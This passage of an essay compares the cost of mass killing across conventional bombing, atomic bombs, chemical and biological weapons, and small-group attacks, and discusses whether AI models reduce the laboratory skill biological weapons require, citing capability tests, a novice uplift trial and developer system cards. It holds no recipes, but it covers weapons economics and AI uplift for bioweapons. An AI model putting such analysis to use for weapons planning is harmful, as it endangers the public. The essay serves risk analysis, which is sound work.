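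Measuring destruction by area changes the price comparison considerably. The last column below shows each weapon's cost per unit of area destroyed, where one unit is the area a one-ton TNT bomb would flatten. All prices are in 2014 dollars.

| Weapon | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent | Cost per one-ton bomb's worth of blast area |
|---|---|---|
| TNT in one-ton bombs | $10,400 | $10,400 |
| Early atomic bomb, average of nine | $144,000 | $3.9 million |
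| Early atomic bomb at Sweeney's $25 million | $16,750 | $455,000 |
| Early atomic bomb at Oppenheimer's $1 million | $670 | $18,200 |
| MX missile warhead | $25 | $1,650 |

At Sweeney's price, the atomic bomb was about 44 times as expensive as TNT for the same blast area. Even at Oppenheimer's price, it was nearly twice as expensive. The MX warhead costs about one-sixth as much as TNT for the same blast area and about 1/400 as much for the same energy.

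Blast area understates the harm an atomic bomb does to people. The War Department reported that the heat burned unprotected skin up to 13,000 feet from an explosion, and that radiation was lethal to an average distance of 3,000 feet. But a larger blast area does not always make a bomb more valuable. Brodie and colleagues pointed out that one bomb of the Nagasaki type would wipe out a small or medium-sized city, and that a bomb fifty times as powerful could do little more. Once the blast covers the whole target, extra power lowers the cost per ton without destroying anything else of value.

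### Dollars per death

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, avoids some of these problems by comparing dollars per death. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he puts firebombing at £5,000 per death, which he tentatively converts to $10,000, and assumes about 100,000 deaths per atomic bomb. He concludes that the atomic bombs built during the war cost roughly as much per death as firebombing, even including the whole Manhattan Project. He thinks they were about ten times cheaper by 1950, when the United States had more than 100 of them.

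The firebombing figure probably comes from John Fahey's doctoral thesis on the British bombing of Germany, *Britain 1939-1945*. The thesis estimates that the campaign cost Britain £2.78 billion, including aircraft, airfields, weapons, fuel, recruitment and training, or £5,914 for each German civilian killed by bombing. A pound was worth about four dollars during the war, so the cost per death was about $24,000 rather than $10,000. Dividing the total cost by the cost per death gives about 470,000 deaths. If the 470,000 includes people killed by American bombers, the British cost per death was higher.

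Christiano's figure for atomic bombs also needs correcting. The War Department counted 70,000 to 80,000 people killed at Hiroshima and 35,000 to 40,000 at Nagasaki, an average of 52,500 to 60,000 per bomb. Dividing the $2 billion cost of the Manhattan Project by the deaths from both bombs gives $17,000 to $19,000 per death. Both of his estimates were therefore too low, but his conclusion that the costs were similar still holds.

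| Method | Cost per death, in wartime dollars |
|---|---|
| British bombing of Germany | $24,000 |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, with the whole Manhattan Project | $17,000 to $19,000 |
| 100 atomic bombs, with the Manhattan Project and $25 million each | $750 to $860 |
| One more atomic bomb at $25 million | $420 to $480 |
| One more atomic bomb at $1 million | $17 to $19 |

The last three rows apply the average death toll of the two 1945 bombs to every bomb, and they leave out aircraft, crews and the government's postwar spending on new plants. With those costs included, the gap between 100 atomic bombs and conventional bombing would be smaller than the factor of about 30 in the table, so Christiano's factor of ten is reasonable. The saving is still hypothetical, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

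Dividing the full cost of a bombing campaign by the number of deaths can also exaggerate the cost of killing, because the British were trying to destroy factories and houses as well. Brodie and colleagues thought that a million-dollar atomic bomb could do a billion dollars' worth of property damage, and called that estimate conservative. At Sweeney's price, the damage would be worth 40 times the cost of the bomb. Brodie and colleagues doubted that the German V-2 rocket, which carried about a ton of explosive, did as much economic damage as it cost to develop, build and launch.

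Consumer prices rose about eightfold between 1945 and the Rwandan genocide in 1994, so British bombing cost about $200,000 per death in 1994 dollars. One more atomic bomb at Oppenheimer's price would have cost about $150 per death. Even this figure, which is very favorable to the bomb, is more than three times the roughly $45 per death for tools and labor in Rwanda.

A later warhead could cost less per death. If a $4.9 million MX warhead killed 500,000 people in a large city, it would cost about $10 per death, or about $48 with its share of the missile included. The death toll is an assumption, as are the Rwandan prices, so the near match with the $45 for machetes means little. But killing with machetes already cost so little that the estimates don't fit a steady fall in cost with each new weapon. Industrial bombing cost far more per death than killing by hand, and nuclear weapons then brought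 the cost back down for the few states able to build them.

### Missions and delivery

Several commenters on Christiano's post objected that he was measuring the wrong thing. One pointed out that conventional bombing campaigns had sometimes delivered more destructive power than the atomic bombs, but an atomic bombing took only one mission. The commenter proposed measuring the time needed to destroy each target. On this view, the advantage of nuclear weapons was that a single long-range bomber could cripple a city.

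Brodie and colleagues had made much the same argument in 1946. Some Army Air Forces officers had played down the atomic bomb by pointing out that two days of routine bombing could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. Brodie and colleagues agreed, but estimated that this would have taken at least 500 bomber sorties, and that the same 500 aircraft could have destroyed 500 cities like Hiroshima if they had carried atomic bombs.

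*The Production Record*, a chapter in a history of the Army Air Forces, puts the cost of the American aircraft program from July 1940 to August 1945 at almost $45 billion, about a quarter of all spending on munitions. With Brookings' adjustment for inflation, that is about 16 times what the country spent on bombs, mines and grenades. The comparison is loose, because the periods differ slightly and many of the aircraft were not bombers, but it supports Grace's view that the planes and crews cost much more than the bombs they dropped, and that the cost of *deploying* weapons may have fallen more abruptly than the cost of energy.

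Atomic bombs also let bombers reach more distant targets. On the first B-29 raid on Japan, each bomber carried about 30 tons of fuel and only 2 tons of bombs. Conventional bombers had to return safely because a campaign needed the same planes repeatedly. Brodie and colleagues argued that an air force could accept losing a plane and its crew if they delivered an atomic bomb, so the plane could fly one way and use nearly its full range.

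General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, drew the same conclusion about cost in the 1946 book *One World or None*. He wrote that destruction from the air had become "too cheap and easy". According to Time's *Science* column, he believed that B-29s with atomic bombs could have done all their damage to Japan in one day, using $200 million worth of bombs. At Sweeney's price, $200 million would have bought only eight bombs, far too few for the dozens of cities that the B-29s had burned, so Arnold was evidently assuming a price much closer to Oppenheimer's.

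These calculations assume that the bombers reach their targets. Other commenters replied to Christiano that early atomic bombs were heavy, the B-29s carrying them were slow, and Soviet jet fighters could have shot many of them down. The Hiroshima and Nagasaki raids did not test whether bombers could get past such defenses, because nobody there was looking out for a lone bomber with an atomic bomb. The United States also had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948, and one commenter cited a claim that most of them were unusable for lack of maintenance.

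Brodie and colleagues argued that an attacker could accept heavy losses if bombs became cheap and plentiful. They imagined a country with 5,000 bombs at $1 million each, whose enemy would lose practically all its industry if 500 of them hit. The attacker could waste nine bombs for every hit and still succeed, spending $5 billion on bombs, or $10 million per hit. Lost aircraft would add to this. Brodie and colleagues noted that a million-dollar bomb cost substantially less than two fully equipped B-17 bombers. If each bomber cost $600,000, for example, losing nine of them for every hit would add $5.4 million per hit.

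For later nuclear weapons, delivery cost more than the warheads or bombs. Each MX missile cost $189.4 million in 1996 dollars, nearly four times as much as its ten warheads. A B-2 bomber cost $2.6 billion and could carry 16 nuclear bombs, which together cost about $78 million. These Brookings prices include development and procurement but exclude crews, training, bases and maintenance. Counting both missile and warheads, the MX's explosive energy cost about $79 per ton of TNT equivalent, five times the price for the warheads alone.

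Across its whole nuclear program, the United States also spent far more on delivering bombs than on making them. According to preliminary estimates in the Los Angeles Times (1995), it had spent $375 billion on the bombs, $2 trillion on delivery systems, and another $1.1 trillion on command systems and air defenses. The country made more than 70,000 bombs and warheads between 1945 and 1990, according to NTI, an organization that works on nuclear security, so the $375 billion comes to about $5 million per weapon.

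The full program cost far more. Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* (1998) puts spending through 1996 at $5,481 billion in 1996 dollars. Divided among 70,000 warheads, that is about $78 million each, or roughly 15 times the cost of the warhead itself. Some of the money paid for defenses that an attacker interested only in killing could do without. But a government without bombers or missiles would also have to pay for some way to deliver the warhead, so destroying a city would cost it more than $5 million.

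## What chemical and biological weapons cost, in estimates and in practice

Biological weapons have a reputation for being far cheaper than conventional or nuclear weapons. According to a much-repeated set of figures, causing civilian casualties across one square kilometer would cost about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with nerve agents and $1 with biological weapons. Writers usually credit these figures to a 1969 United Nations expert panel. If the biological weapons figure were accurate, a group with $10,000 could cause civilian casualties across an area about the size of Lebanon.

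### Where the $1 figure comes from

The panel's fourteen experts concluded nearly the opposite. In the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969), they wrote that these weapons "are not a cheap substitute for other kinds of weapon". They also called comparisons between classes of weapon hazardous and often futile. Their chapter on costs does not include the prices per square kilometer. But the foreword, by Secretary-General U Thant, repeats his earlier statement that small laboratories could make such weapons "quite cheaply, quickly and secretly".

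The experts also estimated the multi-year investment behind a one-megaton nuclear bomb, 15 tons of nerve agent and 10 tons of biological weapons, according to *Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind*, a N.Z. Press Association newspaper story from July 1969. The digitized text is garbled, but the sums appear to be $5 billion to $10 billion for the nuclear weapon and $1 billion to $5 billion for each of the others. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2001) gives the area each weapon could affect if carried by a single bomber, in what seems to be the same comparison. The fourth column below is the investment divided by the area.

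| One bomber's load | Area affected (km²) | Investment | Investment per km² | Popular figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 300 | $5–10 billion | $17–33 million | $800 |
| Chemical | 60 | $1–5 billion | $17–83 million | $600 |
| Biological | 100,000 | $1–5 billion | $10,000–50,000 | $1 |

The investment per square kilometer is at least 10,000 times the popular figure in every row, because it divides the cost of a whole program by the area covered by one bomber load. Spreading each investment over 30,000 to 40,000 loads would reproduce all three popular figures. This may be a coincidence, since the ranges are wide and nobody seems to have documented the original calculation. Even the lowest biological investment falls to $1 per square kilometer only when spread over 10,000 loads, which would nominally cover all the land on Earth almost seven times.

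The estimate of the area covered is also uncertain. The experts thought that one aircraft could spread a biological agent over as much as 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of South Korea, but warned that the area receiving an effective dose might be much smaller. If it were 1,000 square kilometers, the cost per square kilometer would be a hundred times higher. Equal areas also don't mean equal deaths, because in the comparison the nuclear bomb kills 90 percent of unprotected people in its area, the chemical weapon 50 percent and the biological weapon 25 percent.

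Similar figures circulated in Moscow. Hoffman's (2011) *The Dead Hand* reproduces notes from July 27, 1989, when Yuri Kalinin told a commission of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top committee, that biological weapons were the poor man's atom bomb. Kalinin ran Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that secretly developed such weapons. The notetaker, Vitaly Katayev, wrote "Per 1" and then $2,000 for conventional weapons, 800 for nuclear, 60 for chemical and 1 for biological, but did not write the unit. Hoffman mentioned the note in a comment on Wellerstein's (2013) *Doomsday on the Cheap*, a post on the Restricted Data blog, and Wellerstein asked whether the figures might be dollars per death.

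Katayev's note is weak evidence for the popular figures. Three of its four numbers are identical to them, and the fourth, 60, could be 600 with a zero missing. A Soviet official reporting Soviet costs would also more naturally have used rubles. Kalinin was probably repeating a foreign estimate, and he had a program to defend.

In the West, Orient (1989) reported the figures in *Chemical and Biological Warfare*, published in the Journal of the American Medical Association within weeks of Kalinin's briefing. Later writers misreported them. *New Era Threat Iraq's Biological Weapons*, which credits Orient, assigns the $800 to nerve gas. The Fountain's *Biological Warfare* mistakenly describes the $2,000 for conventional weapons as the price of infecting a square kilometer.

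### What the figure leaves out

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Biological and chemical warfare overview extract from Global Catastrophic Risk report 2022* (2023) still describes biological and chemical weapons as cheap to develop, in contrast to nuclear weapons. That comparison may well be correct, but it does not establish what either kind of weapon costs.

The United Nations experts estimated that a plant complex for producing munitions with up to 10,000 tons of the nerve agent sarin a year would cost about $150 million, or more than $1 billion in today's money, before operating expenses. A country would also need research centers, test grounds and depots, and the bombers would cost far more than their bombs, as with later nuclear weapons. It would still have to pay for conventional forces, because no army could rely on chemical or biological weapons alone. The experts nevertheless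 believed that any developing country could acquire a limited capability, either by building a rudimentary one or by getting a better one from another state. They did not state a price for a crude weapon, but their estimates suggest that it would cost much less than an arsenal.

The Soviet program shows that an estimate of $1 per square kilometer could include only a small part of the real cost. Biopreparat grew into a massive research organization from the mid-1970s, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, put the workforce of the whole Soviet program at about 60,000. One plant in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tons of weaponized anthrax in eight months. At the experts' rate of 10 tons per 100,000 square kilometers, that would nominally cover 3 million square kilometers. At $1 per square kilometer, the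 total would be $3 million, or $50 for each person in the program.

The Soviet Union never used this capacity in a war. The program's best-known deaths were in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 Soviet citizens.

Iraq also spent years on a biological weapons program that caused no known deaths in war. According to *New Era Threat Iraq's Biological Weapons*, the program began in 1974 and started mass-producing anthrax in 1989. The starting cultures cost an average of $78 per order. Iraq filled 25 missile warheads, four of them with aflatoxin, a mold poison that can cause cancer years later and so has no obvious use in battle. It fired none of them in the 1991 Gulf War. By the late 1990s, Iraq had lost an estimated $120 billion in oil revenue to sanctions. Richard Butler, who led the UN inspectors, argued that the weapons must be immensely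 valuable to Iraq if it would give up billions of dollars rather than disclose them fully. The sanctions also concerned nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and missiles, so only part of that loss can be attributed to the biological program.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo provides the best evidence of what a wealthy private group could do. Accounts of its chemical weapons program commonly put the cost at about $30 million and the staff at about 80 people, though they differ over what the total includes. The cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13. (Another victim of the subway attack died in 2020.)

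*Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) attributes the low death toll of the Tokyo attack to poor-quality sarin and a crude method of release, and estimates that the attack could otherwise have caused tens of thousands of casualties. Thousands of people did seek treatment, so the attack fell short mainly in deaths and serious injuries. The cult also released anthrax spores repeatedly in Tokyo in the early 1990s but killed no one, a failure that MIT Technology Review attributes to technical problems.

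Aum spent $30 million and killed 21 people, which is about $1.4 million per death and roughly one death for every four people on the staff. The cost per death was about seven times that of British bombing in the Second World War, after adjusting for inflation, and more than 30,000 times the rough estimate for Rwanda. Aum could have killed far more people with far less money if it had used simpler weapons.

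The high cost came mostly from failure. If a program costs *C*, has a probability *p* of working and would kill *D* people if it worked, its expected cost per death is:

*C* ÷ (*p* × *D*)

Suppose a $30 million program has a one-in-ten chance of killing 10,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. The cost is $3,000 per death if success is assumed, but $30,000 per expected death. The chance of failure is less reassuring for the world as a whole, because if a hundred groups each tried such a program, about ten would succeed. One failed program is also weak evidence about whether the chance of success is one in ten or one in a thousand, so it is hard to generalize from Aum's record.

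Some much lower estimates don't account for failure at all. The Fountain reports that Kathleen Bailey, a former assistant director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was "absolutely convinced" that $10,000 worth of equipment could produce a major biological arsenal. Aum had about 3,000 times as much money for its chemical program alone. But Bailey was pricing equipment, and Aum lacked the ability to use its equipment well.

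The American anthrax letters of 2001 show what an attack might cost somebody who already has that ability. About twenty people became ill and five died, according to the encyclopedia article *Warfare*. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefense laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence could not by itself establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, Ivins himself spent very little on the attack because the government had already paid for his training and laboratory. An outsider would have had to find a substitute for everything the government had provided.

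The letters killed five people, far short of mass destruction, but the FBI estimated the total damage at more than $1 billion. A larger attack might cost far more. *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack* (Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid, 1997) modeled the release of three diseases in the suburb of a major city and estimated losses per 100,000 people exposed, ranging from $477.7 million for brucellosis to $26.2 billion for anthrax. These sums measure harm to the victims, not what an attacker would have to spend. They also assume that the release works, the step at which Aum failed.

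### Skill that is hard to buy

The cult did badly despite having money, equipment and university-trained scientists. To explain why, Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study biological weapons programs, emphasize tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn only by practice and cannot fully write down. An experienced laboratory worker may notice that something has gone wrong before any instrument shows it, and may be unable to explain how they knew.

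Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2012) discusses a team that made a living poliovirus from published genetic information. Wellerstein, drawing on Vogel's account, points out that the work did not take much money but did require an expert in virology with about a decade of experience on similar problems. To outsiders, the experiment had seemed to prove that anyone with the information could repeat it. An estimate that counted only the materials would have left out the virologist's expertise, which was the scarcest input.

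In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ouagrham-Gormley adds that organizations can prevent skills from spreading among their members. Secret programs keep workers apart, so someone with a problem may never meet the colleague who has already solved it. When the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to Kazakhstan, the new plant took several years to succeed, even though it received documents and experienced staff from the old one. Aum had no predecessor to learn from, and its leaders valued loyalty as well as competence.

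The argument explains the failures well, but perhaps too easily, since almost any failed program can be said to have lacked some unwritten skill. Bad management or impatience alone could have caused them. The cases are also a small and biased sample, because a cult's failed attacks become public, while a state that succeeded might keep its results secret.

A more direct reply is that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit, because companies turn difficult procedures into kits, machines replace manual skill, and specialist firms do work for customers who could not do it themselves. AI could go further by answering questions as they arise, as an experienced colleague would. Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley's position depends on skills staying hard to acquire even when information and services are plentiful, whereas Amodei's worry about AI guidance assumes that they will not.

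### Cheaper DNA

The best evidence that biology is becoming cheaper is the cost of DNA sequencing. Wellerstein reproduces a graph in which the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome drops from around $10 million at the start of 2008 to about $10,000 four years later. It has since fallen to a few hundred dollars.

Sequencing only reads DNA, and someone making a new organism also has to write it, which is called synthesis. The cost of synthesis has also fallen steeply, but less than the cost of sequencing. Neither is the cost of a weapon, because a laboratory that has bought DNA still has to produce a living organism from it, and an attacker would then have to make the organism cause harm outside the laboratory. Those stages take people, time and repeated testing.

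A thousandfold fall in the price of sequencing does not imply a thousandfold fall in the minimum cost of mass destruction, because the effect on a program's total cost depends on DNA's share of it. If a hypothetical $30 million program spent $100,000 on DNA, making DNA free would reduce the total by only a third of one percent. Cheaper DNA could still matter more than its share of the budget, because it lets researchers make more attempts and learn from their mistakes sooner. It may also make possible a project that nobody could previously have carried out at any price.

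In 2013 Wellerstein guessed that an average medical student was probably still a few decades from being able to make biological weapons in a standard university laboratory, but he found the speed of the trend alarming. AI systems that can discuss laboratory problems have appeared since then, and researchers have begun to test whether they could bring about that ability sooner.

### Does AI replace the missing skill?

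AI already does well on written tests of what looks like tacit knowledge. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) presents 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, meant to be hard to answer with a web search. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. Some knowledge that experts regard as tacit may therefore be merely scattered or unwritten, and a model can put it into words.

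Knowing the steps is still different from being able to carry them out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together modeled part of the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the main set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6 percent).

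Such small numbers cannot rule out a substantial benefit. Even if AI had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6 percent to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would probably not have found a statistically significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest handicap) to 2.62 (a large advantage).

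The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best available. They were beginners with limited time, so the trial does not show what AI could do for trained biologists or for a determined team working for years. But completing these tasks would not have given anyone a weapon, and an attacker would face further obstacles that the trial did not include. The result is evidence that the models of 2025 had not yet made laboratory skill unnecessary, but it is much weaker evidence about later models.

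Government assessments give more cause for concern than the trial's headline result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology task as those with only the internet. But a language model should help more with writing a plan than with the rest of the work. The *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026), backed by more than 30 countries, notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. That is a lower standard than showing that the models do help, though it may be the right one for deciding on safeguards.

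In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a public report on its testing, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with *novel* chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its conclusion mainly concerns people who already have money and skill. AI that made a team of such people faster or more likely to succeed would lower the team's expected cost per death. An amateur could afford such a weapon only if AI could also replace the team. Nobody seems to have published a randomized laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

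## How few people and how little money mass killing requires

The price of a weapon limits how many people could use it. In his 1965 book *On Escalation*, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn applied this idea to an imaginary doomsday machine, a device that could destroy the world. Wellerstein quotes the passage, which works like a ladder of prices:

| Price of the machine | What Kahn expected |
|---|---|
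| About $10 | Somebody would almost inevitably use it, within minutes or at most years |
| Thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Still hopeless, because enough blackmailers and psychopaths have that much money |
| Millions to tens of millions | Much better, but the outlook would still be "very dark" |
| 10 to 100 times more | Better again by an order of magnitude |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | Only the largest nations could build one, and they probably would not do so before a crisis |

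Kahn was describing how the danger depends on the price, and he did not claim that the price was falling. Only the last row describes a machine he thought people could build. In 1960 he had guessed that a well-supported project could produce one within ten years, but he declined to guess what form it would take. Wellerstein multiplies the sums in the table by about ten to convert them to current prices.

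The danger can also grow even if the price doesn't fall. Kahn noted that relatively few people and organizations had access to millions or tens of millions of dollars. Far more have that much today, even after inflation, so a machine with the same real price would have more potential buyers than in 1965.

Kahn could conceive of only one kind of protection against the $10 machine, a "disciplined absolutist power elite" with a complete monopoly on the relevant knowledge. He doubted that even this would last. Wellerstein adds that knowledge is all that matters when materials are cheap, though the materials for nuclear weapons never have been.

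### Why a nuclear bomb is still expensive

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. The fissile material in Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, cost well over $1 billion, according to Wellerstein. The whole bomb's weight in gold would have cost $5 million to $6 million. Production also takes substantial infrastructure, which other countries can look for. Wellerstein thinks this makes nuclear weapons fairly easy to regulate, compared with a weapon that any university physics department could build.

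Countries that built nuclear weapons later could do so for less than the United States spent. When President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's former nuclear weapons program in 1993, he put the cost of the program, which had built six bombs, at 700 million to 800 million rand, or about $220 million to $250 million at the time. In 2013 dollars, that is roughly one-seventieth of the $26 billion Myhrvold gives for the Manhattan Project.

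That comparison probably exaggerates the fall. South Africa spent much of the money when the rand was worth much more in dollars, and it already had uranium mines and a civilian nuclear industry. But it knew from the start that a bomb would work, and it did not need to try several ways of making one at once, as the Manhattan Project did. By most estimates, Iraq spent billions of dollars before the 1991 Gulf War without producing a bomb.

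The minimum cost of acquiring nuclear weapons has therefore probably fallen a lot for states but remained beyond the reach of small groups. Even de Klerk's figure is seven or eight times the $30 million that Aum Shinrikyo reportedly spent on chemical weapons, and the cult, unlike South Africa, had no uranium mines.

A group that stole a bomb would avoid most of these costs. Myhrvold wrote in 2013 that it was only a matter of time before terrorists stole or built a nuclear weapon. He imagined an optimist saying that an attack would take another decade. More than a decade has passed without one, but this is only mild evidence against his view, because a theft could still happen after decades without one.

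### Easy nukes and the apocalyptic residual

Physics determines the cost of fissile material. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physics had been different. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine", went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines Szilard instead realizing that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

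Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could persuade other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, which would spread the secret. If he convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics, some of the dismissed physicists would work out the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Governments could then try to confiscate glass and batteries, but Bostrom expects that people would destroy many cities first. In his optimistic version, the survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance. He concludes that we were lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

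The thought experiment depends on there being people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the apocalyptic residual, and he thinks any large population contains some. Deterrence does not work on them. They might act from ideological hatred, revenge or delusion, or just to see what would happen.

The more a weapon destroys, the harder it can be to make and still endanger civilization. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year, and he thinks most cities would probably survive in it. If the same five people could make a disease that killed billions from a single release, civilization would probably end within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

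The same worry lies behind the earlier example of a million people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of using a weapon in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them uses it is:

1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With N people and a yearly chance p for each, the result is approximately 1 − e^(−Np), as long as p is small. Keeping p at one in a million gives:

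| People with access | Yearly chance of at least one use |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

In the case with a million people, the yearly chance would fall from 63 percent to 9.5 percent if police stopped 90 percent of attempts, and to 1 percent if they stopped 99 percent.

A 63 percent chance of one attack is still far from the end of civilization. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people, so reaching it would take about 1,200 bombs that each killed a million, but the example averages one use a year. Bostrom's scenario requires either far more people with access or a much greater willingness to attack. He suggests that one attack would give other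 people the idea, so attacks would cluster instead of happening independently.

Nobody knows the value of p, but airline pilots allow a rough check, because each can single-handedly kill a planeload of people. Investigators concluded that pilots deliberately crashed two airliners in the 2010s, one in Namibia in 2013 and one in the French Alps in 2015. If the world had about 300,000 airline pilots, that is one such crash for every 1.5 million years of pilots' work. The estimate rests on two events and a guess at the number of pilots. Employers also screen pilots, and someone willing to kill himself and his passengers may not be willing to destroy a city. Still, one in a million does not look absurdly high for people who already have the means.

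### Is mass destruction getting easier?

Bostrom shows what would happen if mass destruction became easy, but does not try to establish that it is becoming easier. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that it is. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these.

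Hanson also quotes a 2018 post by Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford. Sandberg plotted Dupuy's theoretical lethality index and found that scores rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But when he divided the scores by cost, the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons scored about the same. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

Dupuy's scores allow a rough check of whether this is plausible. A one-megaton bomb scores 661.5 million, or 135 points per dollar at Brookings' average price of $4.9 million for an American warhead. Dupuy did not score the AK-47, but he gave a First World War machine gun 12,730. A rifle with that score would match the bomb's lethality per dollar if it cost $94, and at $500 it would offer about a fifth as much. A fivefold difference in lethality per dollar is small given that the bomb scores about 52,000 times as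 high as the gun.

Both prices are recent, so this comparison, too, can't show a trend. It also leaves out the cost of the missile or bomber and the pay of the person holding the rifle. But it does show that a buyer who wanted the most lethality for a small sum would have little reason to choose a bomb.

Hanson's objection is a good reason not to assume a trend, but it is weaker as evidence against one. Small groups so rarely kill thousands of people in an attack that even a complete record would contain very few cases. He also warns against basing policy on extreme and unlikely scenarios, because it is hard to weigh those that call for more government control against those that call for less.

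### Deaths per killer

Kevin Kelly goes further than Hanson, proposing in The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain* that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He asked weapons experts how many people a single attacker could kill, and none of the weapons they named would let one person kill more than hundreds. A person could already kill hundreds long ago by setting a fire, using poison or sinking a ship. Kelly admits he did not search historical records for counterexamples, and he asks readers to send him any they know.

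He is less certain about teams, but suspects that the same rule holds for deaths per person involved. The 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people, which he rounds to at most 150 each. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and he estimates that its two bombs killed 100,000 to 400,000. That is roughly one death per worker, and he puts the upper limit at ten.

Kelly's own numbers give 0.8 to 3.1 deaths per worker, so his limit of ten is generous. With the War Department's lower death counts, the ratio is below one. But the results depend almost entirely on whom one counts as a killer:

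| Attack | People counted | Deaths per person |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 | 19 hijackers | 157 |
| September 11 | 19 hijackers and 100 helpers | 25 |
| Hiroshima | 12 men aboard the bomber | 5,800 to 6,700 |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 130,000 Manhattan Project workers | 0.8 to 0.9 |

The figure of 100 helpers is an assumption that allows for al-Qaeda's planners, trainers and financiers. Myhrvold gives 130,000 as the project's peak workforce, so more people than that worked on it in total, and the true ratio is lower.

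Kelly counts the people who built the atomic bombs but not those who built the hijacked airliners. If he included everyone who designed and assembled the planes, the ratio for September 11 would also fall to a few deaths per person or fewer. He recognizes that the hijackers turned an existing technology into a weapon, but says that even they did not achieve a higher ratio. That ratio still omits the aircraft industry's work, though, and a small group that can use an existing powerful technology does not need to recruit the people who made it.

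Counting workers makes more sense as part of Kelly's explanation for his rule, which is that a project needing many people will meet resistance from some of them. Yet most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb, so they could not object to it. Kelly's explanation therefore depends on how many people must *knowingly* cooperate. If 5,000 workers (an arbitrary figure) knew the project's purpose, the ratio would be 21 to 24 deaths per knowing participant, close to the ratio for September 11 when its assumed helpers are counted.

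Mass killing is also possible with a low ratio of deaths to killers if the killers are numerous and obedient. The Rwandan genocide comes to only 2.5 deaths per killer, assuming 200,000 participants as before. The ratio matters for small groups because they cannot recruit that many people.

The 9/11 Commission estimated that the September 11 plotters spent $400,000 to $500,000, or at most about $170 for each person they killed. Gwern allows for one or two million dollars, or up to about $670 per death. On either estimate, a private group killed thousands of people for far less than the cost of one early atomic bomb. The method then became harder to use, because airlines reinforced cockpit doors and passengers learned not to wait for a hijacking to end peacefully.

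### The deadliest attacks by individuals and small groups

If technology has steadily increased the killing power of individuals, the worst attacks by lone killers should have become deadlier. Nobody seems to have compiled a systematic record of such attacks over several centuries. The table below combines attacks that Gwern lists with five others. Its death tolls exclude the attackers where the sources allow.

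| Year | Attack | Attackers | Deaths | Deaths per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Bath, Michigan | 1 | 44 | 44 |
| 1954 and 1957 | William Unek, two attacks in Africa | 1 | 57 | 57 |
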